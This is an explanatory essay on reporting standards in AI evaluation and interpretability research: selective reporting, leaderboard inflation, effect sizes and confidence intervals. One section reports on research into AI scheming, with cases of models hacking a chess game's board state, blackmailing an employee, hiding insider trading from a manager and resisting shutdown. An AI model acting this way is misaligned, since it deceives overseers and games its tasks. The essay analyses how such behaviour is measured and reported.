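# Reporting standards for interpretability and evaluation studies: negative results, effect sizes, variance explained and normalisation

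## What these studies measure and what a report leaves out

A reporting standard is a rule, or sometimes only a custom, about what researchers must report in a published study: what they measured, how large the effects were, how uncertain the figures are, and what failed. Researchers in medicine and psychology have argued about such standards for decades, and AI researchers began doing so later. The standards matter especially in evaluation and interpretability, because results in these two branches of AI research mostly reach other people as single numbers. Evaluation studies measure what a trained AI model can do or tends to do. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes between input and output, and try to work out what those numbers represent and how they produce the model's behaviour.

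### Evaluations

An evaluation has four parts: a model, a set of tasks, a scoring rule and a score. For example, an evaluator might give a language model 200 science questions, count an answer as right if its final letter matches the key, find 150 matches and report 75%. In an automated evaluation, software grades the answers, and that software is often a language model too, according to the best-practice document of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, 2026).

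A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that many people use for comparison. To illustrate a statistical method, NIST, the United States standards institute, used data from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks. That makes 66 pairs of model and benchmark, and varying the wording of the questions would add more results. NIST has also drafted guidance on running such tests, and Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guidance's three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, then analysing and reporting the results. Evaluators make choices at every stage, but readers see only the final report.

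A score also doesn't show how the model got its answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that two models with identical outputs may compute them quite differently, one robustly and the other through a brittle shortcut. This is why researchers study models' internal computations.

### Four tools for looking inside a model

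A language model splits text into pieces called tokens and processes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a long list of numbers. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation. A "direction" is another list of 4,096 numbers, one weight for each number in the activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives a single number for how far the activation points in that direction.

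A **probe** is a simple predictor that researchers train to read a property from the activations. For a yes-or-no property such as truth, a common version computes p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where h is the activation, μ is the average activation over the training examples, w is the direction learned in training, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Researchers test the probe on examples outside its training set, and an accuracy of 0.94 means it labelled 94% of them correctly.

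A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) is a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one recognisable concept. A variance explained of 0.85 means that these sums account for 85% of the variation in the original activations.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour. A circuit study measures the share of that behaviour the circuit reproduces on its own. If the whole model completes 90% of a set of test sentences correctly and the circuit alone completes 81%, the share is 81/90, or 0.9.

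In an ablation, researchers replace part of a model's activations, for instance with zero or their mean, and let the rest of the computation run as usual. The effect is performance before the ablation minus performance after, so a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% is an effect of 30 percentage points.

Ablation can also check findings from the other tools. A high probe score shows that the activations contain some information, but later layers may never use it, as Barez and colleagues stress. One way to find out is to remove the probe's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

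### An invented study with 120 numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether a direction inside language models encodes truthfulness. An overseer might use such a direction to notice when a model's output contradicts its internal representation of the facts. The team's choices in this example are ordinary ones.

The study uses 3 models and 4 datasets of true and false statements: locations of cities ("The city of Paris is in France"), negated versions of those, comparisons between numbers, and translations of Spanish words. It trains and tests a separate probe for each dataset at 5 layers of each model. It scores each probe on accuracy and on AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, 1 means every true statement scores higher than every false one, and 0 means the reverse. This gives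 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 120 numbers. The abstract reports one of them, in the claim that a linear direction separates true from false statements with 98% accuracy.

Here are the 20 accuracies from the model that supplied the figure, invented like everything else about the team.

| Layer | City locations | Negated city locations | Number comparisons | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.57 |
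| 10 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.93 | **0.98** | 0.79 |
| 22 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
| 28 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

The abstract is accurate but close to useless without the table, because a reader would take 98% for the typical result when it is the highest of the 20. The median is 0.91, and the translations average 0.70. The team could have written the same sentence in the abstract if every result in the table had been 0.97 or 0.98.

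A reader would need to know where the number falls in the table and roughly what the neighbouring numbers are. It would also help to know how the team chose layer 16, because researchers on truth probes choose layers in several ways. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the layer where true and false statements differ most relative to the spread within each group. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests six layers and reports the best-performing one for each combination of model and probe. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) chooses by AUROC under cross-validation, which means scoring on slices of data held back from training. Each method has its uses, but 98% at the best of five layers is a different claim from 98% at a layer chosen by a separate criterion.

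The choice of layer can change a study's conclusion as well as its score. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed every layer of four models on nine tasks. Earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, which looked at a single layer, had described truth as occupying a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction that flips when a sentence contains "not" and one that ignores negation. At that same layer, layer 12, Poulis and colleagues found that the two directions each explain about a third of the truth-related variance. At layer 7 the flipping direction dominates, at about 0.38 against 0.1, and by the middle layers the general one dominates. They interpret the two-dimensional structure as the midpoint of a transition from one direction to the other.

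A reader would also want to know what score is possible without any representation of truth. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained predictors only on the sequences of characters and words in published true/false datasets, with no access to a language model's activations. On most datasets they did little better than chance, but on two datasets of number comparisons they reached 0.97 to 0.99, because the wording of the numbers reveals the answer. If the invented team's comparisons resemble those, the quoted 98% is about what predictors like these would achieve, and the 0.79 on translations may be the better evidence.

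The invented team also never tested its probes on other kinds of statement. All 120 of its numbers come from probes tested on the kind of statement they were trained on, and truth probes have a record of failing on others. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities in Llama-3.1-8B and got near-perfect scores on similar statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 at layers 4 to 10, calling almost all true statements false and almost all false ones true. The problem went away in the middle layers. To look for such failures, the invented team would have to test each probe on all four datasets. That would give 16 pairings instead of 4 and raise the total from 120 numbers to 480. The team might also vary the prompt, since Poulis and colleagues found that instructing a model to judge correctness changes the direction a probe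 finds.

A study of this size can produce too many results for an abstract, or even for the body of a paper. Training on each of nine tasks and testing on all nine, at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, would give 9 × 9 × 32 = 2,592 AUROC values for that model and one prompt. Poulis and colleagues also select results by concentrating on that model in their main text, but readers can check the selection because an appendix gives the results for all four models.

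The invented abstract also gives no sample size, so its 98% could mean 49 correct out of 50 or 1,960 out of 2,000. It reports no ablation either, so only a correlation supports the word "encodes".

### Reproducibility, replicability and preregistration

The 98% is reproducible if someone else can run the team's code on the same data and get the same number. The finding is replicable if a new study of the same question, with new data or models, finds the same thing. To test replicability here, another group would write its own statements, choose other models and check whether it also finds a truth direction.

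Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, use different terms for much the same distinction. They call it "methodological" reproducibility when a result is verified by methods as similar as possible, and "inferential" reproducibility when a conclusion is verified by independent methods. The distinction matters for the invented study because the first kind of check can succeed completely while the second fails. Rerunning the code for the quoted cell would confirm the 98% but wouldn't show how the team came to quote it.

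Preregistration means recording hypotheses and analysis choices, with a date, before seeing the results. For example, the team could have deposited a note that named layer 16, the translation dataset and accuracy as the metric, and predicted a score above 0.75. The score of 0.79 would then have confirmed the prediction. Without such a note, a reader cannot tell whether the team predicted the result or noticed it afterwards.

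Preregistration is hard to apply to exploratory work, because a team that does not yet know where to look can hardly name a layer in advance. Bell and Kampman acknowledge that even psychologists dispute whether preregistration suits computational research. They suggest that researchers could register the rule for making a choice instead of the choice itself, or run preliminary experiments and keep them clearly separate from the later test.

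### Where the worry came from

The psychologist Rosenthal (1979) gave the classic statement of the problem in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results*. He started from a suspicion, which he traced back to papers of the 1950s and 1960s, that published studies are a biased sample of the studies people carry out. By the usual convention, a test of an effect that does not exist still comes out "statistically significant" 5% of the time. In the extreme case, Rosenthal wrote, journals would contain that 5% while the other 95% sat in file drawers at the lab. He did not claim that matters were this bad, but he calculated how many unseen null results it would take to make a conclusion no longer significant.

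Medicine had the same problem, with higher stakes. In a 2009 review for Cochrane, which pools medical evidence, Hopewell and colleagues concluded that a trial is more likely to reach print, and gets there sooner, if its findings are positive (quoted in *Common Misteaks*, a University of Texas teaching page on statistical errors). One response to the problem was to write reporting guidelines. The best known, CONSORT, dates from 1996 and lists what a report of a randomised trial should contain.

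In the early 2010s, well-known findings in psychology failed to hold up. Bell and Kampman cite the claims that a powerful pose builds confidence and that willpower is a resource people use up. Groups of laboratories began repeating influential experiments together, in a series called *Many Labs*. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists, 67% admitted to selective reporting, which ranges from leaving a whole study unpublished to omitting one of its measures.

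Machine-learning researchers took up this issue between about 2017 and 2020. In 2017 Reimers and Gurevych showed that changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off a training run, could produce statistically significant differences in performance. A first workshop on negative results in computer vision took place the same year. Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, criticised the field's habit of having students try modifications until something improves and devising a hypothesis to explain it only afterwards. They called the search "grad student descent", after gradient descent, the standard method for training networks.

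Shared practice has been slow to follow. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced its draft guidance on benchmark evaluations, described consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations as "only beginning to emerge". The draft was open for public comment until March 2026. Barez and colleagues write that interpretability papers often show carefully selected examples, or capabilities where a method happens to perform well, and may leave out negative results, failure cases and any count of how much the method covers.

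## Selective reporting and how it inflates findings

Selective reporting means choosing which results to show, or how prominently to show them, based on whether they support the claim. The invented team did this without falsifying any numbers. It quoted 98%, the highest of 20 accuracies, in the abstract and left the 0.79 on translations for the table.

### Where the selection happens

Publication bias is selective reporting between studies. If five teams look for a truth direction, two find one and only those two write papers, the literature will show two successes out of two. Outcome reporting bias occurs within a single study, when the paper omits the datasets, metrics or training runs that went badly. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, give examples from research on simulating fluids. Some papers reported how fast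 a method ran on certain equations and left out the others. Three compared their method with a strong competitor in the results section or appendix, and with a weaker one in the abstract.

Researchers can also select the hypothesis. Suppose the invented team noticed that its probes did best at layer 16, then wrote an introduction predicting that truth emerges in the middle layers. The table would look like a successful test of that prediction. This is usually called HARKing, or hypothesising after the results are known, and Gencoglu and colleagues named their criticism of deep learning after it. The hypothesis might still be right, but the results that suggested it cannot also test it, because the team would have written a different introduction if layer 4 had done best.

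Weak baselines are harder to classify. A baseline is the existing method or simple predictor that a new method has to beat. A team that tries three competitors and reports only the comparison with the weakest is reporting selectively, while a team that has never heard of the best competitor has made an honest mistake. Either one makes the method look just as good, and readers usually can't tell which happened. The invented team would have a weak baseline if it compared its 98% with the 50% expected from guessing, because Garg's text-only predictors did about as well as the probe on some number comparisons.

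Selective reporting differs from fraud, in which researchers invent or alter data. An auditor who checked the hypothetical team's code and data would find nothing wrong with the 98%. Selective reporting also differs from contamination, in which a model's training data contains the test questions or close copies of them. Contamination inflates the score itself, so publishing every result would not correct it.

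### How large the inflation gets

Suppose a developer trains and tests ten variants of a model, all with a true score of 70. Each measured score has a standard error of 2 points, which is roughly the size of a typical chance error. The highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the centre. The highest measured score will therefore average 73.1, and the developer can report a 3.1-point improvement that is due entirely to chance.

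| Equally good variants tested | Average inflation of the top score, in standard errors | Inflation if the standard error is 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 4.5 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first few variants, so a team can mislead itself with even a small search. A longer test helps, because four times as many questions would halve the standard error and therefore every figure in the last column.

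The table assumes that the variants' errors are independent. If all ten variants answer the same 200 questions, an easy batch of questions raises all their scores, and only the errors they don't share inflate the winner's score. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the inflation for ten variants falls from 3.1 points to about 2.2.

A single comparison can also be exaggerated if journals accept only statistically significant results. Suppose a new training method adds 2 points and a study measures the gain with a standard error of 2. An estimate is conventionally significant when it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which here means above 3.9 points. About 17% of such studies will exceed that threshold, and the gains they report will average 5.0 points, two and a half times the true gain. None of them can report a gain of 2 points, because that is below the threshold.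 This effect, called the significance filter, exaggerates results most in small studies. With a standard error of 0.5, the threshold drops to 1 point, 98% of studies exceed it, and the average published gain is almost exactly 2.

Saidi, Dasarathy and Berisha (2024), in *Unraveling overoptimism and publication bias in ML-driven science*, looked for traces of such a filter in studies that use machine learning to diagnose brain disorders. More data should make a classifier better, or at least no worse, yet in this literature the smaller studies report the higher accuracies. They model the accuracy a team obtains from n cases as

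y = A + αnᵝ + w,

where A is the best accuracy that unlimited data would allow, α and β are both negative, so that accuracy climbs towards A as n grows, and w is an error term. A team publishes only if y exceeds some threshold. The error term has a spread proportional to 1/√n, for chance, and an average above zero that also shrinks as 1/√n, for overfitting to the test set. That kind of overfitting happens when a team keeps adjusting its model and checking it against the same test cases, which is much like testing many variants and keeping the best. Since chance and overfitting fade at the same rate in this model, the downward slope alone doesn't reveal how much of the excess comes from publication bias.

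Saidi and colleagues then estimated A from the published accuracies and compared it with the results of large studies that appeared later. For schizophrenia, diagnosed from brain scans, the estimate was 0.73 (interval 0.70 to 0.81), and a later study with a sample of 1,100 reported 0.80. For autism, the estimate was 0.87 (interval 0.80 to 0.93), but a later study with a sample of 1,026 reported 0.75. The correction for autism may have been too small, or the later study may have had a population that was harder to diagnose.

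A field can also fill up with effects that don't exist. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, of which 10 work. Their studies have 50% power, meaning that each has an even chance of detecting a real effect, so on average they detect 5 of the 10. Of the 90 ideas that don't work, 5% pass the significance test by chance, which adds an average of 4.5 false positives. About 47% of the 9.5 positive results are therefore wrong.

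Those 4.5 false positives would exist even if all 100 studies were published, but publication bias hides the 90.5 negative results. A reader who could see them would know that most ideas in this area fail and would treat a new success with more suspicion.

Outcome reporting bias does create false positives. If each team tries five independent metrics and reports whichever comes out significant, the chance that a useless idea passes rises from 5% to 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. That produces 20.4 false positives. More of the real effects also pass, 9.7 of the 10, but 68% of the positive results are now false. Metrics computed on the same data usually overlap, so the actual increase would be smaller.

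### A count from fluid simulation

Measuring how often this happens in real papers requires knowing what a fair comparison would have been. McGreivy and Hakim, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, could judge this for one subfield, in which many researchers have trained neural networks meant to approximate solutions to partial differential equations faster than standard solvers. These equations relate a quantity such as velocity to how it changes across space and time, and engineers solve them to simulate air, water and plasma. Standard solvers divide space into a grid, and a finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer.

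McGreivy and Hakim looked for every article up to April 2023 that used machine learning to solve a fluid-related equation and compared its speed, or a proxy for speed, with that of a standard solver. They found 358 candidates by searching the publication lists of 258 authors and everything that cited two key articles, and kept 82. Of these, 76 reported that machine learning beat the standard solver, 4 reported that it did worse, and 2 reported similar or mixed performance.

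They checked the 76 claims against two rules. First, a comparison must hold accuracy or running time equal, because a standard solver also gets faster if its user accepts a less accurate answer. Second, the competitor must be an efficient solver for the equation in question. Sixty of the 76 articles (79%) broke at least one rule, 2 were doubtful and 14 passed.

The Fourier neural operator, a well-known network, shows how much a speed comparison can depend on matching accuracy. Its inventors described it as up to three orders of magnitude faster than traditional solvers. On a grid of 256 by 256 cells, they reported 0.005 seconds for the network and 2.2 seconds for a standard solver, but the network was less accurate. When McGreivy and Hakim matched the network's accuracy by running a different standard method on a 7 by 7 grid, the network was only seven times faster. In that test the standard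 method ran on a laptop's ordinary processor and the network on a graphics processor.

McGreivy and Hakim re-ran the comparisons in ten articles in this way, and in seven the standard solver outperformed the network. These were mostly highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so seven in ten is not an estimate for the whole field. The 79% figure is better supported, though it still depends on expert judgement. When they were unsure whether an article met a rule, they counted it as meeting it, and they invited corrections from every article's authors. They received 15 replies, seven agreeing with the verdicts and six disagreeing, and changed six entries in the main table as a result.

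One study examined all 400 articles that cited an influential paper on machine learning for fluid dynamics, and kept the 232 whose abstracts mentioned a positive or negative experimental result. Of those abstracts, 220 reported only positive results, 12 reported both positive and negative results, and none reported only negative results. These counts can't separate publication bias from outcome reporting bias, because an abstract may omit negative results either because the study found none or because the paper reports them only in the appendix. Authors who cite a celebrated success may also be unusually optimistic.

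In another comparison, McGreivy and Hakim try to isolate outcome reporting bias. Researchers in the area know that physics-informed neural networks, a popular method, are slower than standard solvers on fluid equations. McGreivy and Hakim collected 60 articles that used the method on these equations and found that only 5 (8%) mentioned relative speed in the abstract, compared with 61 (80%) of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers. The two groups are not comparable, because an article had to report a speed comparison somewhere to be included in the 76, but not to be included in the 60. Only 7 of the 60 reported one, and 5 of those 7 (71%) mentioned it in the abstract, which is not far from 80%.

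The 7 out of 60 figure is more informative, but even it could have an innocent explanation. McGreivy and Hakim infer that the authors knew their method was slow partly because this is common knowledge in the area, and people often leave out common knowledge.

They also sketched how both groups of articles would look with strong baselines and complete reporting. To do this, they assumed that all 60 articles on the slower method would have reported a loss, and they had to assume outcomes for the 50 weak-baseline articles they did not re-run. They present the sketch as an illustration of the trend, warn readers not to draw precise claims from it, and concede that their evidence of reporting bias is not proof. The sketch also leaves out unpublished studies.

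None of these percentages transfers to interpretability or language model evaluation, where the competing methods and research habits are different. But the causes McGreivy and Hakim propose are not specific to research on fluids. They blame the freedom to make choices after seeing results, combined with a preference for positive results among journals, employers and well-meaning researchers who want to find uses for machine learning. They also noticed that articles with fair comparisons tended to claim smaller improvements, so a very large improvement may be a reason to check the baseline first.

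### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-of-N calculation has a close counterpart on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models run by an organisation called LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model called Bradley–Terry turns the votes into scores. It gives each model a strength β and sets the probability that model i beats model j at

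P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

The leaderboard shows these strengths on a stretched scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time and an 11-point lead means winning about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models. They found that some developers tested several unreleased versions of a model at once under false names, and that LMArena did not require them to publish all the scores. They counted 27 such variants from Meta on the main leaderboard between January and March 2025, just before Meta released its Llama 4 models. They also counted 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Eight of the 13 authors work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and the paper discloses this.

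A developer that tests N variants and publishes the best one reports the maximum of N noisy estimates. Singh and colleagues prove that the expected maximum is strictly greater than the expected score of a single submission if N is at least 2 and the scores vary. Only the size of the effect is disputed.

The paper reports a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* dismisses the 100-point figure as the product of a bell curve whose width the critics picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own simulation, based on real votes, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

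In the table above, the best of 50 equal variants scores 2.25 standard errors too high, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 for each variant. A small experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests a larger standard error. They submitted the same Cohere model under two names and got scores of 1,052 and 1,069, with intervals of about 21 points on either side. If those are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11, and the best of 27 identical variants would score about 21 points too high. Luck alone might therefore add about 10 or 20 points, depending on how many votes each variant collects, but not 100.

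In the experiment, two copies of the same model scored 17 points apart, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. LMArena replied that the two intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct, since with a standard error of 11, two scores for the same model will differ by 12 points on average. But it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only the higher score benefits from the noise.

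LMArena's better argument is that the inflation fades, because visitors keep voting after a model's release and the new votes carry no selection bias. How fast it fades depends on how many votes went into the selection. If 3,000 votes produced an 11-point inflation and the leaderboard weights all votes equally, 3,000 new votes would reduce it to about 5.5 points, and it would take 30,000 to reduce it to 1. Under LMArena's earlier rule, a pre-tested model could appear on the leaderboard after 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. The votes that helped to pick the winner could therefore also count towards its first public score, which is the one that news reports quote. LMArena promised that if more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, it would label a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 votes after release.

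The two sides also disagree about who could test multiple variants. Singh and colleagues describe an unstated policy that favoured a few large companies. LMArena points to rules it published in March 2024, says any developer may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and adds that it helped Cohere evaluate nine unreleased models in 2025. Both accounts could be partly true if the option was open to everyone but only some developers knew about it. Either way, a reader who saw a model's score could not tell whether it was the developer's only attempt or the best of 27.

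### The Llama 4 scores

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. A version of its Maverick model took second place on Chatbot Arena, according to Tweakers' *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren*, but the public could download only a different version. Meta's entry was named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena explained that Meta had customised this version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena said it would add the downloadable version and publish its results.

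Meta did not deny that the versions differed. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the company described the entry as optimised for chat and said it was experimenting with different versions. The leaderboard's rules did not forbid this. The outlets disagree about how open Meta was. Tweakers found that the small print acknowledged the separate version, while heise online found no notice that the results did not apply to the freely available model.

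Meta did deny contamination, which is a separate issue. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, said the claim that the company had trained Llama 4 on the test sets was "simply not true", in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*. He attributed the uneven quality that users were seeing to public implementations that still needed work.

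Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told Melissa Heikkilä of the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit", according to both The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* and Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. Slashdot also quotes his explanation that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* dates the interview to 2 January 2026.

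LeCun's remarks and Al-Dahle's denial on behalf of Meta could both be true, though many readers took the remarks as a confession that contradicted the denial. LeCun described outcome reporting bias across versions of a model. He did not, in those remarks, accuse anyone of training on test questions, which is what Al-Dahle had denied.

Reporting scores from different model variants under one name, as LeCun described, can badly mislead readers even when every number is accurate. Suppose variant A scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, while variant B scores 65 and 78. A table that lists 80 for coding and 78 for conversation under one product name describes a combination that neither variant achieved. The Llama 4 entry on Chatbot Arena is a documented case of a special version being used on one benchmark. LeCun's claim is broader, since he said "benchmarks" in the plural. He was a senior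 insider leaving the company on bad terms, and his quoted remarks don't identify the other benchmarks or explain how he knew.

### When the best score is enough

Developers have a reasonable reply to much of this. A best score shows that a model, a prompt or a direction can reach that level, and the failed attempts don't make the success less real. In a statement on X reported by The Decoder, LMArena similarly defended testing before release as a legitimate way to find the variant that people prefer. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the leaderboard simulation, distinguishes variants that are better from those that only had lucky votes, which the simulation had not done. According to the note, finding the better variants is part of a benchmark's purpose, and the luck averages out as votes accumulate.

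The distinction is right, but it also shows where the reply fails. In the example of ten equal variants, the top one scores 73.1, although none has a true score that high. If the variants' true scores instead have a spread of 2 points, and the standard error is still 2, the winner of ten will score about 4.4 points above the average variant. On average, half of that lead is real and half is luck. The developer has therefore found a better model but overstated how much better it is. Testing the winner again on fresh questions would correct the figure, and takes little compute compared with training ten variants.

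A leaderboard position also compares a model with others, and showing that one model can reach a score doesn't show what the others could reach. Singh and colleagues simulated two families of models, one slightly better on average than the other. The weaker family could rank higher when it tested many private variants and the stronger family submitted only one. Even if every score on such a leaderboard were attainable, the ranking would still partly reflect who had made more attempts.

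Reporting only the best result is much easier to defend when success can be established without statistics. If a language model breaks into a test computer, or an automatic checker accepts its mathematical proof, one success shows that the model can do it, even after a hundred failures. An evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be therefore has good reason to look for its best performance. The number of attempts still matters, because a break-in that works once in 1,000 tries poses a different risk from one that works 900 times. In a safety test, a developer may instead prefer a low score, and could get one by reporting only the prompts that produced the lowest scores.

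The invented team's existence claim would be that some direction in the model separates true from false statements. Its 98% on number comparisons proves that a direction separates those particular statements. But that direction may only be picking up the wording of the numbers, as Garg's predictors did, in which case the team would not have proven that a truth direction exists.

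## Effect sizes and confidence intervals

An effect size is the size of a difference or relationship in stated units. The invented team's 98% needs a baseline to give an effect size. It is 48 percentage points better than guessing, but only 1 point better than a text-only predictor like Garg's that gets 97%.

Statistical significance concerns whether chance alone could easily have produced a difference as large as the one observed. It depends on the number of observations as well as the size of the effect. Suppose one developer tests two models on 100,000 questions each, and they score 70.0% and 70.5%. The half-point difference is significant, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 0.9 points. Another developer has only 50 questions per model, and the scores are 70% and 80%. That difference is not significant, but the estimate is twenty times as large and the interval runs from −7 to 27 points. A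 reader who saw only "significant" and "not significant" would probably pick the first improvement, even though its interval puts it below one point.

Some scales have no natural unit, such as the raw output of a probe before it is converted to a probability. For these, researchers often divide the difference between two group means by the standard deviation within the groups, a standardised effect size called Cohen's d. If both groups are normally distributed with the same standard deviation, a d of 1 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.76. However, d also rises when a dataset is more uniform, because the standard deviation is smaller. The variance explained, R², is another unit-free effect size, with its own problems.

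### Absolute and relative differences

Suppose an update raises the share of a chatbot's answers that contain harmful advice from 0.1% to 0.3%. The share has tripled, an increase of 0.2 percentage points, or 2,000 answers per million. A rise from 30% to 90% is also a tripling, but it adds 60 points. It is simplest to report both rates, because readers can calculate the ratio and the difference from them but can't recover either rate from the word "tripled".

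Relative figures also depend on whether the author reports correct answers or errors. When accuracy goes from 98% to 99%, correct answers increase by about 1% and errors fall by half. The drop in errors is more useful to somebody who has to find and fix every error, but it makes the same result sound much more impressive.

Ratios are especially unreliable when the events are rare. If each version of the chatbot gave 1,000 answers, then rates of 0.1% and 0.3% correspond to one harmful answer and three harmful answers. Even if the two versions were equally harmful, four harmful answers would split three to one or more unevenly about 62% of the time.

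### Whether a model can, and how often it does

One transcript of a model deceiving its user shows that the model can do so, but an evaluator also needs the number of runs to say how often it does. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2025) argue that research on AI "scheming", which they define as the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, tends to blur these two claims.

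They draw a comparison with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. Researchers collected striking anecdotes, such as the chimp Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but didn't work out how often such combinations would turn up by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace eventually recorded and counted every interaction between his chimp, Nim, and its trainers. He found the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and funding for the field collapsed after he published.

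The clearest numerical example in the paper is a study which reported that the models o3 and DeepSeek R1 "often" hack the game when they play chess against Stockfish, a very strong chess program. o3 tried to rewrite the state of the board in 74% of games, and DeepSeek R1 in 8%. Summerfield and colleagues accept the word "often" for o3, but a reader who sees it used for both models cannot tell that their rates differ ninefold. They also object that the study counted unexpected moves as hacks, when these might have been bad moves.

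A rate therefore needs an exact statement of what it counts, which is easy to get wrong. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers added hints about the right answers to test questions. One passage gives 20–30% as the share of cases in which the models' written reasoning mentions the hint, while another gives about the same figure for cases in which it *doesn't*. The failure rate is thus either about a quarter or about three quarters, and a reader who saw only one of the passages wouldn't notice the contradiction.

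Rates also depend on the scenario in which they are measured. In a well-known experiment, a model playing an office assistant blackmailed an employee over an affair. The experimenters acknowledged that their scenario ruled out other ways of reaching the model's goal and put it under strong pressure. The share of runs that ended in blackmail is therefore little evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary office work.

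A control condition turns the rate of a behaviour into an effect size. Many studies give a model two conflicting instructions, such as to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down, and report how often it resists the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues propose running the same conflict with a harmless cover story, in which the model must recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. If the model wavers as often over desserts, the study has measured how it handles contradictory instructions. The more interesting result would be how much more often it resists in the shutdown version than in the dessert version.

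The criticised researchers have a fair defence, and some had already made it in their own papers. The study of a simulated stock trader that hid its insider trading from a manager presented its single example as "an existence proof" and drew no conclusions about likelihood. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, opened a widely cited note on evaluation awareness by warning that the analysis fell short of its usual standard for a paper. Other wording is harder to defend. One abstract says five models have scheming "capabilities", which is an existence claim, but adds that they "readily engage in such behaviours", which sounds like a claim about frequency.

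There is also good reason to publish existence proofs early. Safety researchers want to know about a dangerous behaviour before it becomes common, and rare behaviours add up. A model that sabotages one task in 10,000 would sabotage about 100 in a million. But that argument also relies on a rate, so it supports Summerfield and colleagues' recommendation to accompany every anecdote with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and in what circumstances.

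### What a 95% confidence interval means

Any measured rate or difference is uncertain, and researchers usually express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a procedure that, if its assumptions hold, would give a range containing the true value in 95% of repetitions. For a benchmark, a repetition would mean drawing a new set of questions of the same kind, running the model on them and calculating a new interval for the same true value.

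The 95% describes how often the procedure succeeds over many uses. People commonly misread it as the probability that the true value lies inside the one interval they are looking at, but a reader may know something that makes that interval less trustworthy. In the earlier example, a developer has ten equally good variants, each with a true score of 70 and a standard error of 2. Each variant's interval covers 70 in 95% of repetitions. But if the developer publishes only the highest score, its interval will lie entirely above 70 about 22% of the time.

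Someone who wants the probability that the true value lies in a particular interval needs a Bayesian credible interval. That requires a prior, an assumption about how plausible each value was before the data came in.

If nothing else changes, only about 83% of repeat studies of the same size will get a result inside the original 95% confidence interval, because each repeat has its own sampling error.

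### The interval for a single score

Suppose a model answers a share p of n questions correctly. If the questions are independent, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n),

and the approximate 95% interval is p ± 1.96 × SE. A score of 50% on 30 problems has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/30) = 0.091, so the interval is ±18 points. For 70% on 500 questions, it is ±4 points.

| Questions | Score 50% | Score 70% | Score 90% |
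|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17.9 | ±16.4 | ±10.7 |
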